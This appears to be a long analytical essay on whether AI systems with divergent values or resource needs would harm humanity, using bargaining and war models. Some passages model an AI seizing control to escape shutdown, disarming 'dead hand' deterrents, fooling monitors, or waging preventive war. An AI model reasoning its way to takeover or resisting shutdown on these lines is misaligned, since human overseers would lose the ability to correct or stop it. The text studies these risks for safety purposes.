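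Even an AI with enough alignment might not stay in charge. Suppose caring AIs leave humans a tenth of their resources, indifferent AIs keep everything, and each type multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. The indifferent type spreads unless it is caught and punished often enough. If the penalty is half its resources, monitors have to catch at least one in five. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs and start out catching nine in ten, they can control the indifferent type only while it makes up less than about 78% of the population. Beyond that, it takes over. Developers could also control it by choosing which models to copy and retiring bad ones, as long as they can tell which those are.

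### Would property law protect humans?

Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether powerful AIs share their values and more about whether the AIs obey the law. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his comparison with choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want the locals to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". If AIs used the same law among themselves as they used with humans, people could live comfortably on what they owned. This proposal has an advantage over Smith's because it doesn't require human labour to be worth anything, and people can own property, which the horses replaced by cars could not.

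Law might not protect humans, because AIs could keep it for themselves and make an exception for humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions a historical case of such an exception. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants, and its victims had to surrender everything they owned. This damaged trade in general, because a foreigner who lent money to a Portuguese merchant could not get it back if the merchant went to prison. Portugal therefore had a good economic reason to protect the merchants, but the king and nobles could do little to stop the church. AIs might find it easier to rob humans without alarming one another, since no AI would fear being mistaken for a human.

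Mohseni asks who would enforce the law after humans had lost their leverage. If another AI enforced it, humans would depend on how much that AI cared about them. A built-in constraint against breaking the law would be a form of alignment. Hanson could reply that AIs would enforce property law for their own benefit and that protecting humans too would take little extra effort. That may be right, but human safety would then depend on the AIs never finding it worthwhile to change the rules.

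Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as corporations can. Under present law, an AI is the property of a company that may switch it off or retrain it, so the threat of further punishment does little to deter an AI that already expects this. An AI with rights would have something to lose. For example, it could trade a cancer cure for computing power, which it could then use for its own goals.

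Their argument relies on trade continuing for a long time. In their example, each side gains 3 from every trade, while a successful surprise attack gains 5,000 once and ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than an attack would have gained. They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, so attacking is better from the start. Trade is better in this example only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. A patient AI that traded every day could easily meet that condition, but a 0.1% chance at each trade that the AI will stop needing humans has the same effect as a 0.1% discount.

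Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, each group could keep producing things the other valued, a condition that might not hold with AI.

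They accept that their scheme would stop protecting humans if human labour lost all value to AIs. Selling resources could help only until the AIs had bought them. They expect comparative advantage to delay the loss of labour's value, perhaps indefinitely. In their example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers hires people to maintain its servers because its own time is too valuable. But they also acknowledge that an AI could copy itself, so it might not be short of time in the way a busy lawyer is. The AI may really be choosing between feeding a technician and running another copy of itself, which is Smith's exception again.

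Institutions could also protect humans by ensuring that an AI would lose more than it gained by robbing them. In Mohseni's model, a fully independent and indifferent AI would agree to leave humans the share they need only if a breakdown would destroy a larger share of its output. If humans need a tenth and could destroy 5 units of output, they are safe from an AI that produces 10 units but not from one that produces 1,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest, in passing, a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources AIs value if AIs took over. To keep deterring an AI whose output was growing, such a system would have to threaten more and more resources, and the AI would have a strong reason to disarm it.

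### Would an independent AI leave humans alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett supports rights like those that Salib and Goldstein propose. His example is an AI about as capable as a human that wants as many paperclips as possible. Stealing them might get it locked up or switched off, and it would then make no paperclips. If it could own property and trade, it would do better to earn money and buy them.

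In a discussion below the essay, he agrees that harming humans would become easier as AIs became much stronger, but argues that it would also become less important. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, because they control so little of the world. If they ran the major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

This is a good reply to the argument that an AI would have to remove humans because they are a threat, but a weaker one to the argument that it would want the land and resources they live on. The British officials who moved the Maasai wanted their grazing land, and the Maasai's lack of power made the land easier to take. Barnett anticipates the objection, noting that people clear forests without wishing to harm the animals in them. He thinks humans would fare better than the animals because they can negotiate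 and keep agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up with AIs. He also suggests that AIs might adopt a norm of protecting less capable agents, since each generation could expect a more capable one to follow.

The suggested norm is the most interesting of these reasons because an AI could support it out of self-interest, but AIs could equally agree to protect outdated AIs and leave humans out. Being able to negotiate makes it easier for an AI to reach a deal with humans, but gives it no reason to offer a good one. A commenter on the essay gave an extreme example in which humans accept worse deals as they become less able to resist, until AIs might offer them a painless death in return for not fighting. Both sides would still prefer that deal to a war, which illustrates Mohseni's warning that a bargain only has to be better than no bargain.

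Barnett answered that AIs would create so much wealth that humans would probably end up better off than if AIs had never existed, with at least a comfortable retirement. Mohseni agrees that if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from humans, they would keep what they had before AI even if bargaining failed. But an AI with insatiable goals would still have a use for their land and energy, so the disagreement is again about what the AI would want and how much the Earth would add to its resources.

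A comfortable retirement might also not be enough for people who want to be able to correct the AI. Suppose half of what they value is this control and half is consumption. Suppose also that full control would give them a 50% chance of correcting the AI, and that the AI's goal is otherwise fully satisfied. Mohseni's formula then requires an alignment of at least 0.5 when the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. If full control made correction certain, the minimum would rise to 0.67, because better oversight threatens the AI's goal more. This requirement would remain even if the AI had all the resources it could use.

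Barnett accepts that property rights would not make an AI peaceful if it wanted to do harm for its own sake, for example if its final goal was to steal. He expects such goals to be rare outside contrived examples.

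## AI values that count against humans, and the case that they are the deeper risk

A goal can count against humans without being malicious, even if Barnett is right that few AIs would want to do harm for its own sake. Several such goals come from philosophers who were asking how to do the most good, and an AI could reach them by following the same arguments.

### Replacing humans with beings that have better lives

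The philosopher Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can design artificial creatures that live much better lives and use resources more efficiently. He starts from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't gain a little by doing great harm to future generations, for example by heating the climate. He thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to make a small sacrifice when it would greatly benefit future generations, even if our choice changes who they are. Humans age, fall ill, treat each other cruelly and want things they cannot have. If artificial creatures could fall in love and write novels without these troubles, the land and energy that now support humans would do more good supporting the creatures.

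Shiller does not want anyone to be forced into this or killed. He suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and that the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He would also allow a token number of humans to live on in small communities for the sake of diversity. But his restraint depends on how much weight he gives to the losses of people now alive. An AI that gave those losses less weight might not wait for people to die out.

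Shiller's argument relies on resources being finite. With enough land and energy for everyone, humans and artificial creatures could live side by side, so by the plenty test this is a resource conflict, like the one with the universalist aliens. In Shiller's version, all but a token few humans are expendable. If the AI instead wants the average life to be as good as possible, the conflict becomes one of values, because the AI would not want humans whose lives lowered the average, however much land there was. If ten billion artificial creatures had lives rated 9 out of 10 and ten billion humans had lives rated 5, the average would be 7, and it would rise to 9 without the humans.

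In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain how artificial minds could come to have stronger moral claims than humans. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also enjoy pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. There was little evolutionary pressure for humans to develop such pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments in a fire but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal. Since software is easy to copy, there might soon be so many digital minds that no supply of resources would be enough for them.

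Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that naively respecting them could be disastrous for humanity. They do not conclude that digital minds should get everything. The wiki entry *Super-beneficiaries* mentions one reason not to give them everything, which is that the moral theory behind their claims might be wrong. An AI certain of the theory would not have that reason. It would have nothing against humans, but it would consider them an inefficient way to produce well-being, and therefore expendable.

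### Ending human life out of compassion

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that wants the best for everyone. It understands minds far better than we do and finds that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise. It also finds that humans, by their own standards, care more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence on Earth. In this scenario, humans cannot see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on living.

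More resources would not reconcile this AI to humanity, because they would allow more people to be born, which it wants to prevent. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and Metzinger notes that its supporters generally want people to stop having children and don't want to kill anyone. An AI that shared their scruples would not consider living people expendable, but it would want them to stop having children. Metzinger thinks humans would immediately declare war on such an AI, so many people might die even if it had never planned to hurt anyone.

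Metzinger stresses that he is not making a prediction. He also describes an alternative in which the AI changes human brains until life is worth living by the AI's standards, so that it would have no reason to object to human births. People who did not want an AI to redesign their minds might still find survival on those terms unacceptable.

### Protecting animals from humans

*Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, discusses a thought experiment that Yudkowsky posed to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being stuck inside a computer owned by extremely slow-moving aliens who have something like factory farming. Fridman could escape and take over their world. If he would be tempted to do so for the sake of the farmed creatures, he can see why an AI might be tempted to take over our world.

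Humans slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. If an AI counted each of those deaths as a thousandth as bad as a human death, it would count the slaughter as equivalent to 80 million human deaths, more than the roughly 60 million that occur each year from all causes.

Such an AI would not have to want humans dead. Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't kill all the aliens to escape. Carlsmith also mentions Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children, and look for a way to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture. An AI that treated us the same way would let us live but close the farms. Cheap meat grown without animals might settle this conflict for people who care only about the taste, but not for people who value hunting or raising cattle.

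An AI that valued untouched ecosystems above everything else would be more dangerous. People change almost every place they live in, so it might not want them anywhere on Earth. An AI concerned about animal suffering could even turn against the animals. Because wild animals suffer so much, Shiller thinks the claim that we should replace all animal life on Earth is about as plausible as his main thesis.

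### Punishment and spite

Spite is a willingness to give something up so that someone else has less. In the earlier model with two parties, a spiteful AI has a negative *k*, and the humans' condition is how well off they are. Suppose such an AI can take ten units of energy and leave humans ten, or take nine and leave them none. If its *k* is −0.2, it scores 8 in the first case and 9 in the second, so it gives up a unit of energy to leave the humans with nothing. If the supply doubled and the humans' share doubled with it, the AI would have more reason to harm them.

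An AI that wanted to punish humans might keep them alive to do so. They would not be expendable, because the AI would lose something it cared about if they died, but their lives might be worse than death. Humans are therefore not safe just because an AI wants them to survive.

Christiano thinks training gives AIs much less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave humans, because spite would rarely earn an AI any reward. Developers might still make AIs spiteful by accident if they trained them to compete with each other or taught them that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

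### Keeping an improved copy of humanity

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. If it then replaced people with the improved copies mentioned earlier, he would count that as killing them.

An AI might learn from millions of conversations to value people who are grateful and ask interesting questions. Real people are often tired, rude or repetitive. The AI could build companions without these faults, or it could remove the faults from existing people by altering them a little each day. If it only wanted good company, existing people would be expendable to it, though with plenty of resources it could build the companions and leave them alone. But if it disliked seeing people in poor condition, as a restorer dislikes seeing dirt on a painting, it would have a reason to alter them however many resources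 it had. It would keep humans, but on terms they might reject.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a beetle experiment to show that pursuing a harmless-sounding goal can have strange results. In the late 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with low population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae. None learned to eat less. Unlike selective breeding, a superintelligence would know that people find such results horrifying. But that knowledge would not stop it if it wanted to keep the human population stable and did not care what people thought of its methods.

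### Why values might be the deeper risk

There are three main reasons to think that value divergence is a deeper risk than competition for resources:

1. A resource conflict kills people only if the AI gives too little weight to their survival, so its values already decide the outcome.
2. An AI would gain so little by killing humans that even a faint preference for or against them would matter more than the gain.
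3. Plenty would end a resource conflict but leave a value conflict in place.

Each of these claims is largely true, but the first is about any difference in values, including indifference to humans, while the third is about values that oppose humans. An AI that cares only about digits of pi has very different values from ours but no objection to us. The first claim therefore gives no reason to expect an AI to object to humans.

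We could just as well reverse the first claim and say that an indifferent AI kills people only when resources are scarce. Such an AI takes farmland because it wants the land and does not care about the farmers. The farmers would be safe if it did not want the land, or if it cared about them.

Circumstances can also make an AI with fairly ordinary values dangerous. By the earlier estimates, an AI with an equal rival might lose about 2% of its resources by pausing for two days to protect people. Rich countries together give less than 0.5% of their national income in foreign aid. An AI twice as generous to humans would give up less than 1% of its resources, so it would still refuse to pause. Many people might die as a result, and the race between the two AIs would explain their deaths at least as well as the AI's values would.

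### Which way a faint preference would point

The second claim is Christiano's. By the earlier estimate, a patient AI without a rival would lose about 1.5 parts in a hundred billion of its resources by delaying a month. Suppose the AI's weight on human survival is equally likely to fall anywhere between minus a millionth and plus a millionth. If sparing humans took no resources, the AI would kill them whenever its weight was negative, which is half the time. The loss from the delay changes its decision only when the weight is positive but smaller than 1.5 parts in a hundred billion. That happens about once in 130,000 cases, so the AI's attitude to humans decides almost every case.

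In this example, though, the AI's attitude saves humanity as often as it dooms it. The calculation supports the claim that values would matter more than resources, but it does not show that hostile values are more likely than friendly ones.

The calculation also assumes that every AI has some preference about humans. If nine in ten AIs gave human survival a weight of exactly zero, the tiny gain from killing people would decide the outcome in those cases, and humans would die.

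### Would an AI have goals about humans at all?

A goal drawn at random would probably not mention humans. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of wanting at least fourteen stars to exist, or a particular red button to be pressed at least once. An AI with one of these goals would not care how people live. More ambitious goals that don't mention humans could still lead to a fight over energy or land. If AIs had random goals, we should therefore expect many more resource conflicts than value conflicts.

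Developers do not pick goals at random, however. Their models learn from human writing, much of which is about how people ought to live and what they deserve. That writing includes arguments that the world would be better without humans. Shiller's paper and Metzinger's essay are both available online, as are replies to them. An AI trained on this material is more likely than one with random goals to have attitudes towards humans, including hostile ones.

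Most of those attitudes will probably be favourable, since most writers value human life and developers train their models to treat people well. But training on human writing also makes some value conflicts more likely. An AI that had never learned anything about ethics, for example, could hardly become an anti-natalist. Researchers have begun to measure the values of current models, so this question need not remain purely speculative.

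### Would reflection bring values together?

An AI that thought carefully about ethics might come to agree with thoughtful humans. In *An even deeper atheism*, another essay in his series, Carlsmith considers the weaker hope that humans would come to agree with each other. He calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not unwanted goals. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of a bridge finds out when it collapses. An AI that wants to end human reproduction will not discover from any experiment that it should want something else.

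Carlsmith also borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The trains follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split, with one line going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Moral theories likewise agree about familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor, because people designed them to fit those cases, but they can disagree completely about what to do with unlimited power. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible might support the same charities today, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with life and the second would remove all life from it.

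In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor doubts that there is one correct way to teach an AI ethics. If the AI infers people's values from their behavior, it will never conclude that their desire to live is a bias, because this method treats whatever they choose as what they value. If it asks what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, the answer depends on how it resolves their inconsistencies. Its makers would have to settle these questions before it could help them with ethics. They would also have to decide whether to let it reach a conclusion that almost everyone rejects.

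This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a wise AI would inevitably become an anti-natalist, or that it would inevitably value humanity. Even if an AI came to agree with thoughtful humans, the outcome would depend on which humans. Shiller is thoughtful, and his reflections led him to favour human extinction. If an AI's maker shared Shiller's views but not his objection to force, an AI whose goals perfectly matched its maker's would be hostile to everyone else.

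### How different is too different?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that an AI could produce an almost worthless future if its values lacked just one part of ours. For example, an AI that did not value variety might have people repeat a single perfect experience forever.

A small model makes it clearer when this would happen. Suppose an AI has ten units of effort to divide between making people's lives happy and making them varied. Each unit produces one unit of happiness or variety. People value their lives at happiness × variety, so a life without any variety is worth nothing to them. The AI uses a similar formula, with a weight *w* on happiness:

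AI's score = happiness^*w* × variety^(1 − *w*)

It does best by spending 10 × *w* units on happiness and the rest on variety. When *w* is 0.5, it makes the same choice people would.

| AI's weight on happiness | Happiness | Variety | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A slightly wrong balance does people very little harm, but leaving out variety altogether makes their lives worth nothing. If people valued happiness *plus* variety instead, their lives would be worth 10 in every row, and the AI's mistake would do no harm. The effect of a difference in values depends on what is missing and whether anything else can make up for it. Carlsmith cites a similar observation by the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific kinds of slight difference.

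Carlsmith adds that if value is this fragile, humans should fear each other too. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience forever. If one of them became all-powerful, the resulting future might be worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that none of us should trust anyone else with the future, or even ourselves after reading a book that changed our minds.

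Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He points out that people with different values have managed to live together partly because none of them could take over the universe, and he suggests that the danger from AI is largely about the balance of power. This doesn't reassure him much, because AI may upset that balance, and a world with several powerful AIs could still be terrible for humans if none of the AIs cared about them.

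A reader of the essay objected to the idea that adding powerful beings with different values always makes things worse for us. Population growth also adds people whose values differ from ours and reduces each person's share of power, yet the reader doubted that anyone would be better off, even in selfish terms, in a world of 800 million people instead of eight billion. The reader allowed that AIs might be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

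In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes a case where very different values do little harm. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips, which they store in their garages without bothering anyone. Through honest trade, they gradually become richer and more powerful than everybody else combined. They end up using most of the future's resources for paperclips, but leave other people far more than anyone has today. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste of what the future could have been, but he thinks it would be quite unlike a massacre and would not justify the same kind of violent resistance.

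The sect's neighbours are safe because its members respect other people's lives and property. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible values pleasure, as most humans do, but if that were their only goal, they would have a reason to turn human bodies into something that could feel more pleasure with the same atoms. The distance between an AI's goals and ours is therefore a poor guide to whether it would kill us. We also need to know whether it gives any weight to what other agents want, and whether it has what Carlsmith calls "meddling preferences" about what they do with their own lives and property.

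### What "deeper" could mean

Calling value divergence the deeper risk could mean that it explains more of the danger, is more likely to cause a disaster, or is harder to fix.

An AI's values probably do explain more than scarcity does. Suppose an AI is about to take over the world's farmland, and we can change either its values or the amount of land. Making it care enough about the farmers would keep them safe even in a shortage, while giving it more land would keep them safe only until it had filled that too. This is less true of AIs in a close race, where a fair amount of care might not be enough. In most of these cases, however, the AI is a danger because it cares too little about humans, and it need not object to them at all.

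The claim that hostile values are the most likely cause of a disaster has less support. Christiano's argument about faint preferences is one of the best reasons to think that values would matter more than resources, but he considers a war between AIs more likely to kill humanity. His comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* also give three examples of preferences that could lead an AI to kill people. Only one of them, that the AI might just not like humans very much, is a value conflict. The other two are that it might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or that it might be too impatient to delay its expansion.

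The best argument that values are the deeper risk is that hostile values may be harder to correct. Giving human survival a weight of one billionth could be enough to make a patient, indifferent AI spare us, but adding that billionth would make no practical difference to an AI that gives our survival a weight of minus one thousandth. Hostile values may also be harder to notice. Metzinger's hypothetical superintelligence is altruistic and helps people in many ways before it decides that there should be no more of them, so a test of its altruism would not reveal a problem.

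Abundant resources could even make a value conflict worse. An AI that is short of energy may have more important uses for it than preventing bullfights, but once it has energy to spare, it can also act on its mildest objections to how humans live.

Still, some value conflicts would be easier to settle than some resource conflicts. An AI that objected only to factory farming might leave us alone once we replaced it with another source of meat, while an AI that wanted to compute ever more digits of pi would always have a use for our land.

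## Fear, failed bargains and which conflicts can be settled

Most conflicts end without violence because fighting wastes things that both sides want. A union and an employer may argue over a pay rise and still both prefer a settlement to a long strike. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why the same reasoning doesn't prevent all wars. If both sides know that a war will harm them both, they could agree in advance on roughly the outcome it would produce and avoid the harm. Goldstein, who with Salib proposed giving AIs legal rights, applies Fearon's question to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025).

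### Why a deal is usually possible

Suppose humans and an AI dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability *p*, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. Each side can then expect:

AI's expected share from war = *p*(1 − *d*)
humans' expected share from war = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect war to leave it with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total. Both sides would do better with any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6.

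More generally, the AI prefers a share *x* to war if *x* is more than *p*(1 − *d*). Humans keep 1 − *x*, and prefer that to war if it is more than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both prefer the deal when:

*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), apparently a misprint, since it would leave no room for a deal in the example. The correct range is exactly *d* wide, so there is some room for a deal whenever war destroys anything, and more destruction leaves more room.

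The deal may still be harsh. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, it won't accept less than 72% of the pot, and humans will concede up to 92% to avoid a war, which could leave them with as little as 8%.

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs that are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker ones would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. In the model, a vastly superhuman AI has a *p* close to 1 and faces a *d* close to 0. If *p* is 0.999 and war would destroy only a ten-thousandth of the pot, the range still exists, but it gives humans between 0.10% and 0.11%. The AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, so humans could rely only on its caring about them or needing them. The model is therefore mainly about a period when each side could badly hurt the other.

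### Disagreement about who would win

Bargaining can fail if both sides are too confident. Suppose the AI and the humans each think they have a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each then expects to get 0.56 of the pot by fighting, and no deal can give both sides that much. If each put its chances at 60%, it would expect 0.48, and they could still make a deal even though at least one of them was wrong. Overconfidence rules out a deal only if the two estimates add up to more than 1 / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the pot that war destroys. Here that threshold is 125%.

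Fearon gives the example of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't use this knowledge to get a better deal. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

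An AI's strength would be even harder to judge. Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to turn test scores into odds of winning a war, that humans and AIs have never fought one, and that biological and chemical weapons may not work on machines. He accepts that both sides might be equally unsure without disagreeing. But he expects them to analyse evidence differently, and he thinks people who see AIs as obedient tools may not take the possibility of defeat seriously. Each side would also have a reason to bluff.

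Secrets about strength are a harder obstacle to peace than secrets about preferences. Baliga and Sjöström explain in their survey *Causes of War* (2024) that if both sides know the odds, a mediator can offer each a share equal to its chance of winning. In the example, each would get 0.5, which is better than 0.4 however much either side minds fighting. If the sides have secret information about their strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because weak sides would claim to be strong unless the claim carried some risk of war. This is a good argument for measuring what AIs can do, even if nobody can be sure what they want.

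### Promises that lose their force

Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose humans and an AI are evenly matched now, but the AI will soon have an 80% chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Once stronger, the AI will insist on at least what it could expect from fighting, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so humans can count on no more than 0.36. If they fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The AI could promise them half forever, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger. It could also give them everything until then, but that wouldn't matter much to people who cared about the long run.

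Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this leads to war. If both sides are patient, the side that is losing power prefers to fight now when:

rise in the other side's chance of winning > *d* / (1 − *d*)

If war destroys a fifth of the pot, humans do better to fight now only if the AI's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If it would rise only to 70%, humans could later keep up to 0.44 of the pot, so they would do better to wait.

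A preventive war is one fought to stop a rival from growing stronger. Israel had this motive when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. In the example, the humans would start the war, but an AI that expected this might attack first.

Goldstein thinks AI makes large shifts in power likely. More computing power and data make AIs more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs can help build better AIs. He cites a later argument by Fearon that bargaining may still prevent war if power shifts smoothly, and suggests limiting how fast AIs improve.

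Some concessions would themselves shift power, such as humans letting an AI improve itself or an AI accepting an off switch. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar problem, in which paying a rival can make it more dangerous. They call it Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. An AI that wanted only computing power might be hard to satisfy, even though computing power is easy to divide, because giving it more could also make it stronger.

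### Limits that both sides recognise

Goldstein's third concern is that a war between humans and AIs could easily become a total war. He gives each side two options, with these payoffs:

| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights without limits |
|---|---|---|
| **You limit the war** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **You fight without limits** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best by matching the other. It should limit the war if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to limit it too.

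The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies find such limits by settling on lines that both can recognise without discussion, such as a coast, a river or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. The limits work best when they protect both sides. An army that spares enemy civilians hopes the enemy will spare its own. An AI with no civilians gains nothing from that rule, and a ban on biological weapons protects only the humans. Many data centres are in or near cities, so an attack on the machines could kill a lot of people.

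Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's old proposal for "price lists", which could match each human city to a computing cluster that humans would destroy if AIs attacked the city. AIs might have more to protect than Goldstein allows, because they would run on chips and electricity. Both sides would need power stations, for example, so both might accept a rule against attacking them.

### Attacking out of fear

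A side that wants nothing from the other may still attack because it expects to be attacked. Such a pre-emptive war makes sense only if striking first brings a big advantage. Baliga and Sjöström call this situation the Hobbesian trap, after Hobbes's account of fighting from distrust.

Suppose each side could be any of ten types, with equal probability. The first type always attacks. The second attacks if it sees at least a 10% chance that the other side will, the third needs at least a 20% chance, and so on up to 90%. The first type alone creates a 10% chance of attack, so the second type attacks too. That raises the chance to 20%, so the third type attacks, and the panic spreads until all ten types attack. Nine of them would have preferred peace, and both sides might be among those nine. If every type except the first needed at least a 20% chance, only the first would attack.

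The risk of being switched off could also give an AI a reason to attack. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that gets one unit of reward at each step and values each step 1% less than the one before. If humans have a 1% chance of switching it off at each step, its future is worth:

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50 units

If the AI took control, its future would be worth 99 units minus whatever it lost in the takeover. It would therefore gain from a takeover in which it lost less than about 49 units. If the risk of shutdown were only 0.1% per step, cooperating would be worth about 91 units, and the AI would gain from a takeover only if it lost less than 8. With no risk of shutdown, the AI would have no reason to take over.

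The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success even if trying had no other downside. The AI could be rewarded for almost anything, so it need not want anyone's land or object to how people live.

Soares worries that humans might build a rival AI, a possibility that would give even a very powerful AI a motive for preventive war. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that surviving humans would build a rival that took half of everything. The AI's expected loss would be one part in two million, about 33,000 times the earlier estimate of its loss from a month's delay. An AI that gave human survival a weight of a billionth would therefore accept a month's delay to let humans survive, but it would not accept this risk.

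An AI wouldn't necessarily have to kill anyone, because it could take away the chip factories and watch for new ones. Powell describes a similar choice for states, which may prefer a war to paying forever for the forces that deter one. The AI's choice would depend partly on how many resources it would need to watch people, and Soares and Christiano disagree about that.

Trying to keep an AI under control could create fear. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) reports an argument by Totschnig that a period when humans and AI could each harm the other might push them into rivalry and even war. In Saklakov's figures, the AI's gain from a takeover rises with the risk of shutdown, which partly supports this argument. But giving up the off switch would weaken humans and give them more reason to be afraid.

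### Can a yes-or-no question be settled?

Things that come in amounts, such as land or money, are easier to bargain over than yes-or-no questions, and many value conflicts seem to be of the yes-or-no kind. Fearon calls these yes-or-no issues indivisible. One of his examples is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War.

People can often get around the problem with a side payment, in which one side gives the other something of value in return for giving way. Baliga and Sjöström mention that Carthage avoided a war in 238 BC by giving Rome Sardinia and 1,200 talents. People can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts.

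Powell argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war, because the two sides could draw lots. Suppose the pot is a single machine that humans and an AI cannot share. War at even odds still gives each side 0.4 on average, but a coin toss gives each 0.5, so both should prefer the coin toss. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, so this is another commitment problem. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Clifton adapts the idea to AI. The two sides could run a simulation of the war that both trust and give the machine to the simulated winner.

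Powell's logic is sound, but it helps little in the most extreme value conflict. If an AI wanted humans not to exist and won the coin toss, people would have no reason to keep the bargain, because losing a war would be no worse for them than keeping it.

Side payments can also stop settling value conflicts when resources are plentiful. Suppose humans gain one point of enjoyment from each bullfight, and the AI that objects to bullfighting loses two. While electricity is scarce and each unit is worth one point to either side, the AI can offer humans 1.5 units to cancel a fight, which leaves both half a point better off. Once humans have all the electricity they can use, the offer is worth nothing to them and the bullfights go on.

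Better information does not always bring peace, either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he could not "see any way of accommodating him". If an AI had goals that humans could not live with, discovering this might also make war more likely.

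### Sacred values

Some people refuse on principle to trade away what they are fighting over. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that all the participants opposed. Absolutists, who would not give way however much their people gained, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

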